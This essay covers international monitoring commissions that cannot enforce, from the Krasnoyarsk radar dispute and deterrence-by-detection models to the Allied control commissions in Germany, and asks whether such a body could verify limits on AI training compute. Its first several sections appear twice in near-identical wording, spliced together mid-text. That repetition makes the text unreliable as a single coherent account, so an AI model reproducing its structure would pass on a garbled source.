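# International monitoring commissions without enforcement power, and whether one could verify limits on AI training compute

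## Monitoring, verification and enforcement: what a commission can and cannot do

An international monitoring commission is a body that governments set up to check whether states keep an agreed limit, most often on weapons. Its inspectors visit sites, count equipment, read records and report what they find, but they cannot punish a breach. If a state hides artillery or turns inspectors away, the commission can tell the governments that created it, and those governments decide how to respond. Since 1919, states have repeatedly founded such bodies to monitor defeated armies, ceasefires, nuclear material and chemical weapons.

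Artificial intelligence has made these bodies newly relevant. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a hypothetical agreement among a few leading countries, under which anyone who wants to train an AI model with more than some large amount of computation must first get an independent auditor's approval. Other proposals go further and would set an upper limit on that computation, known as a compute cap. Someone would have to check compliance with either rule. Whether a commission without power to punish could do so depends partly on chips and data centres, and partly on the much older question of what inspection can achieve without enforcement.

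### Three separate jobs

Monitoring means observing and recording what a state does. Verification means gathering evidence and judging from it whether the state complies. Enforcement means stopping a breach or punishing the violator, through measures such as sanctions, seizure or force. For example, a roadside camera monitors traffic by recording number plates and speeds. An official verifies a breach by checking the camera's calibration, reading the plate and concluding that the driver broke the limit. Fining the driver is enforcement, but speeding drivers often aren't fined. Chayes and Chayes (1993) observe in *On Compliance* that average speeds on American interstate highways are perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and that police rarely pursue drivers within that margin.

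A Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows that monitoring, verification and enforcement are also separate tasks in arms control. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to restrict missile defences, required each side to put early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward. Monitoring established that the Krasnoyarsk radar stood seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border and pointed northeast over Siberia. Verification also required judging the radar's purpose, because the Soviet government maintained that it tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. To enforce the treaty, the United States made progress on future agreements depend on settling the issue, but according to Chayes and Chayes it never seriously pursued withdrawal from the treaty. After years of argument, the Soviet Union admitted the breach and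 agreed to eliminate the radar.

*Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai 2002), a study of who collects information on treaty compliance, separates monitoring from enforcement because the people best placed to discover a breach often cannot act on it. A body that only monitors and reports may still affect what states do, because others need evidence of a breach before they can punish it. The United Nations Security Council's sanctions committees, for instance, use panels of experts to collect information on breaches of arms embargoes. Revill, Katz and colleagues (2021), in *Tools for Compliance and Enforcement from Beyond WMD Regimes*, call these panels the committees' "eyes and ears on the ground". Evidence can also put pressure on states by threatening their reputations. Revill and colleagues think such pressure has largely succeeded under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on public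 rights in environmental matters, where a nine-member committee issues findings and recommendations. They add that domestic politics and geostrategic tension can weaken this pressure, and one would expect both when rivals agree to limit arms.

A commission can also reassure the parties that comply. As Baker points out, a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a motive to cheat first. A credible clean report can therefore preserve an agreement even if the inspectors never catch anyone. How much it reassures depends on how likely the inspectors are to detect cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating. If inspectors would catch a cheat 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm, a clean report lowers that estimate to about 5%. If they would catch a cheat only 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to about 17%.

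And some breaches are mistakes, which a monitor can find and help correct. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully met their duty to report how much of the chemicals they consumed each year. According to Chayes and Chayes, a group of experts found that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries. These states could not produce the figures without technical help, so threatening them would have been pointless.

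### What a commission borrows from governments

Governments give a commission its mandate, access, money, staff and rule for making decisions, and they can withhold or withdraw any of these.

A commission's written mandate sets out what it may inspect, where, how often, and to whom it reports. Even competent inspectors can fail if the mandate is narrow. According to Baker, the rules in the early decades of nuclear inspection concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and the system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. To use their powers, inspectors also need practical access, including visas, open gates and punctual escorts. A state can end this access overnight, but others will notice and grow suspicious.

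Inspection costs little compared with armaments, but a commission's budget can still be insecure. A sum that is trivial to a large contributor may be most of what the commission has, and the contributor can simply pay late. Staffing is also difficult. Much of the expertise sits inside governments, so commissions often rely on secondment, in which a government lends its own employees. Seconded staff know the equipment, but they also have careers to return to, and the inspected state may reasonably wonder whether they share what they learn with their own governments. Members of the Aarhus committee serve in a personal capacity, which reduces the problem for legal review but is harder to arrange when the work requires weapons engineers.

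The decision rule determines whose votes are needed to open an inspection or adopt a finding. A suspected state can be outvoted under majority rule, but under unanimity it can block a finding against itself. If only a few named members hold a veto, they can protect themselves and their allies, while other states remain exposed. The default when members fail to agree also matters, as the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) show from trade law in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade treaty, adopting an expert panel's report on a dispute required consensus. The losing party could therefore veto the report, and members used sanctions only once in the agreement's history. The World Trade Organization, which replaced the old arrangement in 1995, kept the panels' work much the same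 but reversed the default. A report now took effect unless members unanimously rejected it, so the losing party could no longer block a report alone.

### When the chance of detection deters

How good does inspection have to be? A simple model gives a first answer. Let G be what a state gains if it cheats and nobody notices, and let p be the chance that somebody does. Suppose that detection comes early enough to deny the state its gain, and that other governments then impose a further cost S. Take compliance as worth zero. Cheating then brings G with probability 1 − p and costs S with probability p, so its expected value is

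(1 − p)G − pS.

This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

p > G / (G + S).

The chance of detection needed to deter a state depends only on the ratio of S to G. If other governments would impose a penalty three times the gain (S = 3G), any chance above 25% is enough. If the penalty would be a fifth of the gain (S = 0.2G), the chance must be above 83%. If they would only deny the gain (S = 0), no chance of detection is enough, because a state that is caught is no worse off than if it had complied, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

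The model assumes a state that weighs gains and losses evenly, makes one decision, knows all the quantities and never faces a false accusation. It also leaves out the cost of the attempt. Including that cost, k, lowers the threshold to (G − k)/(G + S). Inspection can then deter even without a sanction. If a secret programme costs 30% of the gain from succeeding, it is not worth starting once the chance of detection exceeds 70%.

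Late discovery has the opposite effect. If it comes too late to deny the gain, and k is again zero, the condition becomes p > G/S, and no amount of inspection works unless the penalty others impose is larger than the gain. Carter administration officials had timing in mind when they defined "adequate verification" as the ability to identify significant attempts at evasion in time to respond effectively.

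For a commission without enforcement power, the most important assumption is that others always respond to a detected breach. Let r be the chance that they do. If they don't, the cheat keeps its gain and suffers no penalty, so the product of p and r has to exceed G/(G + S). If S = 3G, the chance of detection has to exceed 25% when a response is certain, and 50% when the odds of a response are even. If the chance of a response is 25% or less, even perfect inspectors deter nobody. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP 2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, maintains that Washington is usually reluctant to act on opponents' breaches because it wants to protect the arms control process. This claim is polemical, and Krasnoyarsk supports only half of it, since the United States stayed in the treaty and still got the concession. But NIPP is right to focus on r. Inspectors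 can raise p, but G is largely fixed by the terms of the limit, and S and r depend on other governments.

The threshold applies to the whole life of a secret programme, which may have to survive several inspections, so each inspection can have a lower chance of finding it. If four inspections have equal and independent chances, an overall chance of 25% requires only about 7% per inspection, and an overall chance of 83% requires about 36%. Independence is a generous assumption, though, because a site that inspectors missed because it was on nobody's list will still be unlisted at the next inspection.

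### Management or punishment

All of this assumes a state that calculates whether to cheat. Chayes and Chayes think such states are rare. They presume that governments generally keep their treaties, though they admit that nobody can test this statistically. They ask, for example, how one would weigh Iraq's unbroken respect for its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They argue instead that recalculating costs and benefits for each decision takes effort, so bureaucracies follow the existing rule. They add that a treaty already reflects the interests of those who negotiated it, and that officials feel bound by law.

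When breaches do occur, Chayes and Chayes usually trace them to vague wording, a government's incapacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. Both superpowers were tempted to exploit vague wording. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms forbade deliberate concealment from the other side's satellites and similar means of observation, and in the agreement's early years the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while modifying them. For such problems, Chayes and Chayes recommend an approach that came to be known as management: clearer rules, better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They consider sanctions costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect.

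Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties, but argue that this is poor evidence that enforcement doesn't matter. States choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones they can keep without much trouble. One therefore has to control for the depth of an agreement, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

In the illustrative model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and can punish cheating only by suspending cooperation for a time. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a suspension of two periods. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. These numbers depend on the model's chosen parameters and should not be applied to arms control. The more important result is that deeper limits are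 harder to enforce, which is also true under the deterrence condition. If S stays fixed while a stricter limit doubles G, the required chance of detection rises from 25% to 40%.

Their historical evidence is suggestive. The 1972 interim agreement froze land-based missile launchers at existing levels, and its 1979 successor allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. They also cite economists who doubt that the Montreal Protocol required much more than polluters were already willing to do, which weakens one of the managers' favourite examples. The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers were built at about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. It is hard to attribute these violations to ambiguity or lack of means.

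Agreements at the end of the Cold War eliminated whole classes of missiles and cut strategic warheads by 40% with no provision for enforcement, which is awkward for Downs and colleagues. They reply that these cuts may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system that had driven the arms race was disappearing. That may be right, but a measure of depth that depends on guessing what states would otherwise have done is easy to adjust after the fact, and this weakens the thesis as a general law. I think it is safest to treat depth as a warning about particular limits.

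## Monitoring, verification and enforcement: what a commission can and cannot do

An international monitoring commission is a body that governments set up to check whether states keep to an agreed limit, most often a limit on weapons. Its inspectors visit sites, count equipment, read records and report what they find. They cannot punish a breach. If a state hides artillery or turns inspectors away, the commission can tell the governments that created it, and they decide how to respond. Since 1919, states have repeatedly set up such bodies to monitor defeated armies, ceasefires, nuclear material and chemical weapons.

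Artificial intelligence has made these bodies newly relevant. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, imagines a few leading countries agreeing that anyone who wants to train an AI model with more than some large amount of computation must first get an independent auditor's approval. Other proposals go further and would set a limit on that computation, called a compute cap. Someone would have to check compliance with either rule. Whether a commission without power to punish violators could do this depends partly on chips and data centres, and partly on much older questions about what such a commission's inspections can achieve.

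### Three separate jobs

Monitoring means observing and recording what a state does. Verification means gathering evidence and judging from it whether the state complies. Enforcement means stopping a breach or punishing the violator, for example through sanctions, seizure or force. On a motorway, a roadside camera monitors drivers by recording their number plates and speeds. An official verifies a breach by checking the camera's calibration, reading the plate and concluding that the driver broke the limit. The fine is enforcement, but drivers who speed often don't receive one. Chayes and Chayes (1993) observe in *On Compliance* that average speeds on American interstate highways are perhaps ten miles an hour above the limit, and that police are unlikely to pursue a driver within that margin.

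The dispute over a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk shows that monitoring, verification and enforcement are also separate in arms control. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted US and Soviet missile defences, required each side to put early-warning radars on the edge of its territory, facing outward. Monitoring established that the Krasnoyarsk radar stood seven hundred kilometres from the nearest border and pointed northeast over Siberia. Verification also required a judgement about the radar's purpose, because the Soviet government maintained that it tracked objects in space, which the treaty allowed. To enforce the treaty, the United States linked progress on future agreements to a settlement of the issue, but according to Chayes and Chayes it never seriously pursued withdrawal. After years of argument, the Soviet government admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the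 radar.

*Information Systems in Treaty Regimes* (Dai, 2002), a study of who collects information on compliance under different treaties, separates monitoring from enforcement because the people placed to discover a breach may not be able to act on it. Enforcement still depends on detection, so a body that only monitors and reports may affect what states do by supplying the evidence on which others act. For example, the United Nations Security Council's sanctions committees use panels of experts to collect information on breaches of arms embargoes. *Tools for Compliance and Enforcement from Beyond WMD Regimes* (Revill, Katz and colleagues, 2021) calls these panels the committees' "eyes and ears on the ground". Evidence of a breach can also embarrass a state into complying. Revill and colleagues think reputational pressure has largely succeeded under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on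 public rights in environmental matters, where a nine-member committee issues findings and recommendations. They add that domestic politics and geostrategic tension can weaken such pressure. Both would probably affect a limit on arms between rivals.

A commission can also reassure the parties that comply. A government that suspects its rival of cheating has a motive to cheat first, as Baker points out, so a credible clean report can preserve an agreement even if the inspectors never catch anyone. A clean report is more reassuring when the inspectors are better at detecting cheating. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival is cheating, and the inspectors never raise a false alarm. A clean report lowers the government's estimate to about 5% if the inspectors would catch a cheat 80% of the time, but only to about 17% if they would catch one 20% of the time.

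Some breaches are also unintentional, and a monitor can find them and help put them right. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half of its members had fully reported their annual consumption of the chemicals, as the treaty required. Threatening the others would have been pointless, because a group of experts found, as Chayes and Chayes relate, that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries that could not produce the figures without technical help.

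### What a commission borrows from governments

A commission depends on governments for its mandate, access, money, staff and rule for taking decisions, and governments can withhold or withdraw any of these.

A commission's mandate sets out in writing what it may inspect, where, how often, and to whom it reports. If the mandate is too narrow, even competent inspectors can fail. According to Baker, nuclear inspections in their early decades concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Inspectors also need access in practice, including visas, entry to sites, and escorts who arrive on time. A state can end that access overnight, but others will notice and draw conclusions.

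*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) leaves the cost of inspection out of its model because it is typically negligible next to the cost of arming. That is reasonable for states, but a sum that is trivial to a large contributor may be most of a commission's budget, and the contributor can pay late. Staffing is also difficult. Much of the expertise sits inside governments, so a commission may have to rely on secondment, the lending of a government's own employees. These employees know the equipment, but they also have government careers to return to, and the inspected state may reasonably wonder whether they share their notes with their own governments. Members of the Aarhus committee serve in a personal capacity, which is easier to arrange for legal review than for work that requires weapons engineers.

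The decision rule determines whose votes are needed to open an inspection or adopt a finding. A suspected state can be outvoted under majority rule, but under unanimity it can block a finding against itself. If only a few named members hold a veto, they can protect themselves and their allies while everyone else stays exposed. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) uses trade law to show that the default outcome when members disagree also matters. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the post-war trade treaty, adopting an expert panel's report on a dispute required consensus. The losing party could therefore veto the report, and members used sanctions once in the agreement's history. The founders of the World Trade Organization, which replaced that system in 1995, reversed the default so that a report took effect unless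 members rejected it by consensus, which meant the losing party could no longer block it alone.

### When the chance of detection deters

A simple model gives a first idea of how good inspection has to be. Let G be what a state gains if it cheats and nobody notices, and let p be the chance that somebody does. Suppose that detection comes early enough to deny the state its gain, and that other governments then impose a further cost S. Take compliance as worth zero. Cheating then brings G with probability 1 − p and costs S with probability p, so its expected value is

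(1 − p)G − pS.

This is negative, and cheating does not pay, when

p > G / (G + S).

Only the ratio of S to G matters. If other governments would impose a penalty three times the gain (S = 3G), any chance of detection above 25% is enough to deter an attempt. If the penalty would be a fifth of the gain (S = 0.2G), the chance must exceed 83%. If they would only deny the gain (S = 0), even certain detection is not enough, because a state that fails is no worse off than if it had not tried, and any chance of success makes the attempt worthwhile.

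The model assumes a state that weighs gains and losses evenly, makes one decision, knows all the quantities and never faces a false accusation. It also leaves out the cost of the attempt itself. If that cost is k, the threshold falls to (G − k)/(G + S), and inspection can deter even without a sanction. For example, if a secret programme costs 30% of the prize, it is not worth starting once the chance of detection passes 70%.

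Deterrence is harder if discovery comes too late to deny the gain. With k again zero, the condition becomes p > G/S, and no amount of inspection works unless the penalty others impose exceeds the gain. American officials under President Carter had something like this in mind when they explained "adequate verification", which Chayes and Chayes describe as the ability to identify significant attempts at evasion in time to respond effectively.

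For a commission without enforcement power, the most important assumption is that others always respond to a detected breach. Let r be the chance that they do. If they don't, the cheat keeps its gain, G, and avoids the penalty, S, so the chance of detection, p, multiplied by r has to exceed G/(G + S). If S = 3G, inspectors need a 25% chance of detecting a breach when a response is certain, and 50% when the chance of a response is even. If that chance is one in four or lower, even perfect inspection deters nobody. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is usually reluctant to act on opponents' breaches because it wants to protect the arms control process (NIPP, 2026). That claim is polemical, and Krasnoyarsk supports only half of it, since the United States stayed in the treaty and still got the concession. But NIPP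 is right to focus on r. Inspectors can raise p, but the terms of the limit largely determine G, and other governments determine S and r.

The threshold applies to the whole life of a secret programme, which may have to survive several inspections, so each inspection can have a lower chance of finding it. If four inspections have equal and independent chances, each needs only about a 7% chance to reach 25% overall, or about 36% to reach 83%. Independence is a generous assumption, though, since a site missed for being on nobody's list is likely to be missed again for the same reason.

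### Management or punishment

All of this assumes a state that calculates whether to cheat, and Chayes and Chayes think such states are rare. They presume that governments generally keep their treaties, but acknowledge that this can't be tested statistically, because there is no clear way to weigh, for example, Iraq's unbroken respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They rely instead on three more modest arguments: recalculating costs and benefits at every turn takes effort, so bureaucracies follow the rule they have; a treaty already reflects the interests of those who negotiated it; and officials feel an obligation to obey the law.

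Chayes and Chayes usually trace breaches to vague wording, a government's incapacity, or the time that social and economic change takes. Both the Soviet Union and the United States probed the limits of treaty wording. The 1972 interim agreement on strategic arms forbade deliberate concealment from national technical means, a state's own intelligence tools such as satellites. In the agreement's early years, the United States put opaque shelters over missile silos while modifying them. For such problems, Chayes and Chayes and others who share their view recommend management: better ways of settling disputes, technical and financial help, and more transparency. They consider sanctions costly, hard to mobilise and of doubtful effect.

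Downs and colleagues accept that states generally comply with treaties, but argue that this is poor evidence that enforcement doesn't matter. States choose which treaties to sign, and mostly sign ones they can keep without much trouble. A fair test therefore has to control for the depth of an agreement, which is how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it.

In an illustrative model, two countries start with tariffs of 100% and can punish cheating only by suspending cooperation. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5% needs a punishment of two periods. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty, and even permanent suspension cannot support a cut of more than about 37%. These numbers depend on the model's parameters and do not carry over to arms control, but the deterrence condition also becomes harder to meet as limits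 get stricter. If a stricter limit doubles the gain from cheating (G) while the penalty (S) stays fixed, a required chance of detection of 25% rises to 40%.

Their historical evidence is suggestive. The 1972 interim agreement froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at existing levels, and its 1979 successor allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. They also cite economists who doubt that the Montreal Protocol required much more than polluters were already willing to do, which weakens one of the managers' favourite examples. The Washington Naval Treaty, in force from 1923, was far more ambitious, and its parties broke it repeatedly. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by a fifth. These violations are hard to attribute to ambiguity or lack of means.

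Agreements at the end of the Cold War eliminated whole classes of missiles and cut strategic warheads by 40% with no provision for enforcement, which seems to count against the thesis of Downs and colleagues. They reply that these cuts may be shallower than they look, because the Soviet system behind the arms race was disappearing. They may be right, but their measure of depth depends on guessing what states would otherwise have done, so it is easy to adjust after the fact. The thesis is probably easier to defend as a warning about particular limits than as a general law.

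Either side of this dispute could be right about a compute cap, depending on where governments set it. If they set it well above anything developers plan to train, a commission might spend most of its time on the kind of problem the managers describe, such as deciding what counts as one model. A cap below the next planned generation of models would be deep, and its success would depend on what other governments did about a breach.

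### Inspection that reveals too much

If a deeper limit needs a higher p, states could in principle accept more inspection, but they often refuse. Coe and Vaynman offer an explanation that applies even to a state with nothing to hide. In their model, one state may try to arm in secret while a rival watches and may notice. Each attempt is costly and may fail. A deal rewards the first state for restraint, and the state complies as long as the reward it would lose if caught outweighs the expected gain from arming. This logic is close to that of G and S. The faster a state could build the forbidden weapon, and the greater that weapon's effect would be, the closer the monitoring has to be. A ban on all nuclear weapons therefore needs tighter monitoring than a limit of one hundred.

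They add that monitoring itself can shift the military balance, because inspectors who check a base for prohibited missiles also learn how one might attack it. A workable deal therefore needs enough inspection to show whether each side is complying (the transparency requirement), but not so much that it leaves the inspected side vulnerable (the security requirement). If the minimum needed for transparency exceeds the maximum that security allows, there is no deal, even though both sides would be better off with one. The model implies that if inspection revealed only compliance, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and inspection would never have to be perfect.

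How much inspection threatens a country's security depends on what is being limited and what is near it. Plants that make the explosive material for nuclear weapons are large, few and slow, so inspectors can monitor them without searching the whole country. Turning that material into a weapon is quick, small-scale work that looks like conventional explosives testing and could happen at many military bases, so checking for it would expose all of them. Inspection also harms security less where civilian firms own the sites and a free press already reports most of what an inspector would learn.

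Coe and Vaynman test the argument on Iraq after 1991, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. In the interwar talks, Britain resisted the inspections that a general limit on arms would have required, because it feared they would reveal its weaknesses, while France insisted on them. Limits on large warships succeeded, in their account, because espionage could verify them without inspectors. This seems to conflict with the naval history that Downs and colleagues rely on, in which the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. Both may be right, since ships are easy to count from a distance but their tonnage is hard to measure. Coe and Vaynman add that the arms races they study make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, though that figure doesn't show how much of the arming was caused by the problem they describe.

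An international commission might reduce the conflict by keeping the details confidential and reporting only whether the state is complying. The inspected state would still have to trust the commission's staff. Coe and Vaynman note that inspectors may include spies who recruit sources or gather targets for an attack, and Iraq's government obstructed inspections in the 1990s out of a similar fear.

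### Why compute looks countable

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, in which chips process a large body of data and adjust the model's numerical settings. Large runs use AI accelerators, which are chips built for training and running AI models. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers, such as a multiplication. Training compute is the total number of FLOP in a run, and a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. Ten thousand accelerators that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute looks countable because a large total takes many chips or a long time, usually both, and because the chips are physical objects that sit in buildings and draw power. An inspector who knows how many chips there are, how fast they run and for how long can put an upper bound on the training compute without reading any code.

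Baker judges verification relatively tractable for this kind of AI development, for much the same reason. He also expects that any threshold would need revision as better algorithms get more out of each FLOP. But an upper bound on compute is often too loose to show whether a cap has been broken, since a data centre with enough chips to break it may be using them for something else. Coe and Vaynman contrast warships, which are large and easy to distinguish from civilian goods, with cyber weapons, which are neither. Accelerators fall somewhere between, because they are physical objects but the same chip can be used for a forbidden training run or a hospital's software. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) treats this as a general dilemma of arms control, because states want to limit the military use of a technology without giving up the civilian one. To tell the uses apart, inspectors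 may need evidence about the software and data on the chips, which companies and governments guard closely. Baker thinks the difficulties would shrink to a size that nuclear arms control has managed before, provided that somebody first develops secure ways to inspect the chips without exposing what they hold.

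## The Allied control commissions in Germany, 1919–1930

The first large trial of inspection without the power to punish took place in Germany after the First World War. The German army had lost but withdrew in good order, and the arms factories of the Ruhr, the country's main industrial region, were intact. The Treaty of Versailles of June 1919 therefore limited German arms, and the Allies sent officers to check that the German government complied.

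### Limits and powers

The treaty allowed Germany an army of 100,000 volunteers, in no more than seven infantry and three cavalry divisions. It abolished conscription and the General Staff, which had planned Germany's campaigns. It also set maximum numbers of guns, machine guns, rifles and shells, confined arms production to factories that the Allies approved, and banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. It did not limit military spending, so Germany could legally spend heavily on military research. Marshal Foch, who had commanded the Allied armies, had wanted to control spending too, according to Tanner's (1992) chapter in the UN study *From Versailles to Baghdad*.

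Three Inter-Allied Commissions of Control, one each for the army, the navy and the air force, supervised Germany's disarmament. The U.S. State Department's *Inter-Allied Commissions of Control* reprints the articles that set out their powers, with official notes. Article 205 entitled them "to proceed to any point whatever in German territory" as often as they liked. Germany had to give them any documents they considered necessary, provide the labour to destroy its surplus weapons while they watched, and pay all the costs.

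The total cost of the commissions seems uncertain. The State Department's notes give figures for the three commissions that total about 28.8 million gold marks, while Tanner gives more than 38 million by 1924. *Momentous Transition*, a 1927 report in TIME, gave $15 million, or around 63 million marks. Charging Germany meant that the commissions did not have to ask other governments for money, but it gave Germans a grievance. TIME described some 200 officers who had lived well at Germany's expense for seven years, each with a car and a German chauffeur.

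The mandate covered a wide area, but under Article 203 the commissions supervised only those clauses that had a deadline. *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968), a study for the US arms control agency, reports that the military terms contained 23 deadlines, which covered only about half of the conditions. The permanent bans, such as those on importing arms and making poison gas, had no deadline, so it was unclear who should check them.

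Britain and the United States wanted the commissions to leave once Germany had disarmed, but France wanted supervision to last. They compromised on Article 213, which required Germany, for as long as the treaty remained in force, to assist any investigation that the Council, the executive body of the League of Nations, thought necessary. The Council could order an investigation by majority vote.

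The commissions had no enforcement power. As Burns and Urquidi point out, the French word *contrôle* means checking or auditing, which describes their work better than the English "control". An inspector who found a door locked had to appeal to the Conference of Ambassadors, a weekly meeting of Allied ambassadors in Paris. Foch chaired the Conference's military advisory committee, and the Allied heads of government kept the largest decisions for themselves.

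### Inspection without a starting count

According to Tanner, the commissions had about 400 officers and another 1,000 staff, and made 33,381 visits in 39½ months of inspection, or about 845 a month. His number of officers may be too low, since Burns and Urquidi cite 337 for the Military Commission alone and another 236 still working for the Naval Commission in August 1921. Even so, General Morgan, a British member of the Military Commission, thought the staff was far too small.

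The commissions also started late. The treaty did not enter into force until January 1920, mainly because of uncertainty over whether the United States would ratify it, and in the meantime the German army demobilised without inspectors present. Hundreds of thousands of weapons passed into civilian hands, and the government said it had already destroyed many others. By the spring of 1922, according to *New York Times* figures cited by Tanner, Germany had destroyed about 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and 13,000 aircraft. But without knowing how many rifles there were at the start, inspectors could not work out how many were left.

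The treaty also did not define "war material", and the Conference of Ambassadors left the definition to the inspectors. Morgan wondered whether the term covered a field kitchen, an ambulance, or an unbored ingot of gun steel. Factories were even harder to judge, because nitrogen compounds go into both fertiliser and gunpowder. General Bingham, who ran the armaments sub-commission, also found that the machines for making sporting and military rifles were practically the same. The officers decided case by case. They wanted to stay at the most important sites rather than visit them, and eight settled in Essen, the home of the Krupp works. The German government objected that the right to visit often did not allow them to remain, but Foch overruled it.

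Some owners and officials hid weapons. In one Saxon factory, inspectors found 600 concealed barrels for 105 mm guns. Since the authorities would not lead inspectors to such stocks, the commission paid informers up to 2.5% of the value of what they revealed, to a maximum of 10,000 marks. The German government had advanced the money. Tanner repeats the commission's claim that 20 million denunciations gave it nearly perfect information. That number is hard to believe, since it would mean about one denunciation for every three people in Germany, but informers clearly supplied information that official declarations did not.

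The German liaison officers who were supposed to help the inspectors often obstructed them. They referred questions to higher authority, warned that workers might attack visitors, or failed to appear, which gave the officer in charge of a site an excuse to refuse entry. In January 1921 the Naval Commission complained of "continuous and increasing obstruction" and said that the destruction of war material had almost stopped. Crowds stoned Allied vehicles at Ingolstadt and Passau. Tanner dates these attacks to the autumn of 1924 and cites Burns and Urquidi, but they give the date as October and November 1922, relying on an account Bingham gave in 1923. Bingham called the attacks abnormal and said the work had otherwise gone smoothly.

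### Threats, occupation and votes

The inspectors could establish that Germany was behind schedule, but the Allies couldn't agree on why. At San Remo in April 1920, the British prime minister, Lloyd George, and his Italian counterpart, Nitti, argued that the German government was sincere but could not carry out the terms amid strikes and uprisings. The French premier, Millerand, thought it was lying. Whether the Allies should give Germany more time or impose sanctions depended on who was right.

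Reports from the field did not settle whether Germany was acting in good faith. In June 1920 Bingham wrote that, apart from some guns made at Essen and other small incidents, he could not point to any definite violation of the disarmament clauses. The fortifications sub-commission thought the German government's behaviour "well calculated to delay". Foch's committee had drafted a protest against German "bad faith", but Lloyd George had the phrase changed to "lack of goodwill".

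On 5 May 1921 the Allies agreed on the London Ultimatum, threatening to occupy the Ruhr unless Germany immediately accepted their demands on disarmament and reparations. Germany gave in. By August, Foch's committee had reported that the listed weapons were destroyed, that stocks were down to treaty levels and that the military schools had closed or changed their purpose. Tanner gives the ultimatum much of the credit. That seems right for the weapons but less so for the size of the army, which Foch's committee had already put at 100,000 in December 1920, after the Allies had extended the deadline.

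In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr because Germany had defaulted on reparations. The German government answered with passive resistance and refused to work with any inspection team that included French or Belgian officers, and the British would not inspect without them. Burns and Urquidi count three inspection visits in 1923. The threat of occupation had probably worked in 1921 because Germany could avert it by disarming. The 1923 occupation was over reparations, so disarming would not end it, and Germany had little reason left to admit inspectors.

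The Allies changed the voting rule in the same year. Until then the Military Commission had decided by majority, which Tanner says gave France a controlling interest because French officers had taken the places meant for Americans. He gives France four of nine votes in a footnote but three of eight in his chart, and neither is a majority. His claim fits the footnote better. If Belgium voted with France, as its usual sympathies suggest, the two would have had a majority of five out of nine by the footnote's count, but only a tie of four out of eight by the chart's.

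The British and others resented French influence, and in 1923 the Conference of Ambassadors required unanimity instead. British officers could now veto the commission's activities, which according to Tanner slowed considerably. It is difficult to tell how much of this was due to the new rule, because the Ruhr crisis had stopped nearly all inspection anyway. The rule did not prevent a large inspection once the governments wanted one.

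### The general inspection and the last 5%

After the long gap, the inspectors' earlier findings were out of date. *German Armaments*, a press report of June 1924, cited the view of *The Times* that Allied officers had thought disarmament almost complete eighteen months earlier but now had to inspect again to verify it. Chancellor Marx was willing to let them return, on conditions. He wanted them to start with factories and, as TIME reported, to leave the general inventory of armaments until the latest possible date.

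The Allies issued another ultimatum in May 1924, and Germany accepted a general inspection on 30 June. By then the new French premier, Herriot, and the British government had promised that the commissions would leave once Germany met five conditions from an Allied note of 1922. These concerned the police, the conversion of factories, surplus weapons, figures for the weapons Germany had held at the armistice, and laws on conscription and the arms trade. Germany hoped the general inspection would be the last, but the Allies refused to promise that.

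Inspectors began work on 8 September 1924 and made more than 2,000 visits over about five months. In November, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Military Control* (1924), the German foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, said the commission would undoubtedly admit that Germany was "completely disarmed".

The commission admitted no such thing. Tanner reports that Germany had complied in 95% of cases, but the figure does not reveal how much the other 5% mattered. A simple count gives a forbidden General Staff no more weight than an undelivered field bakery. In January 1925 the Allies named six continuing breaches:

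- Germany had revived the General Staff under another name.
- The army was recruiting and training men for short terms, which could build up a reserve larger than the treaty allowed.
- Many factories had not converted to civilian work.
- Germany still held surplus war material.
- The police kept their military character.
- The government had not passed or carried out all the required laws.

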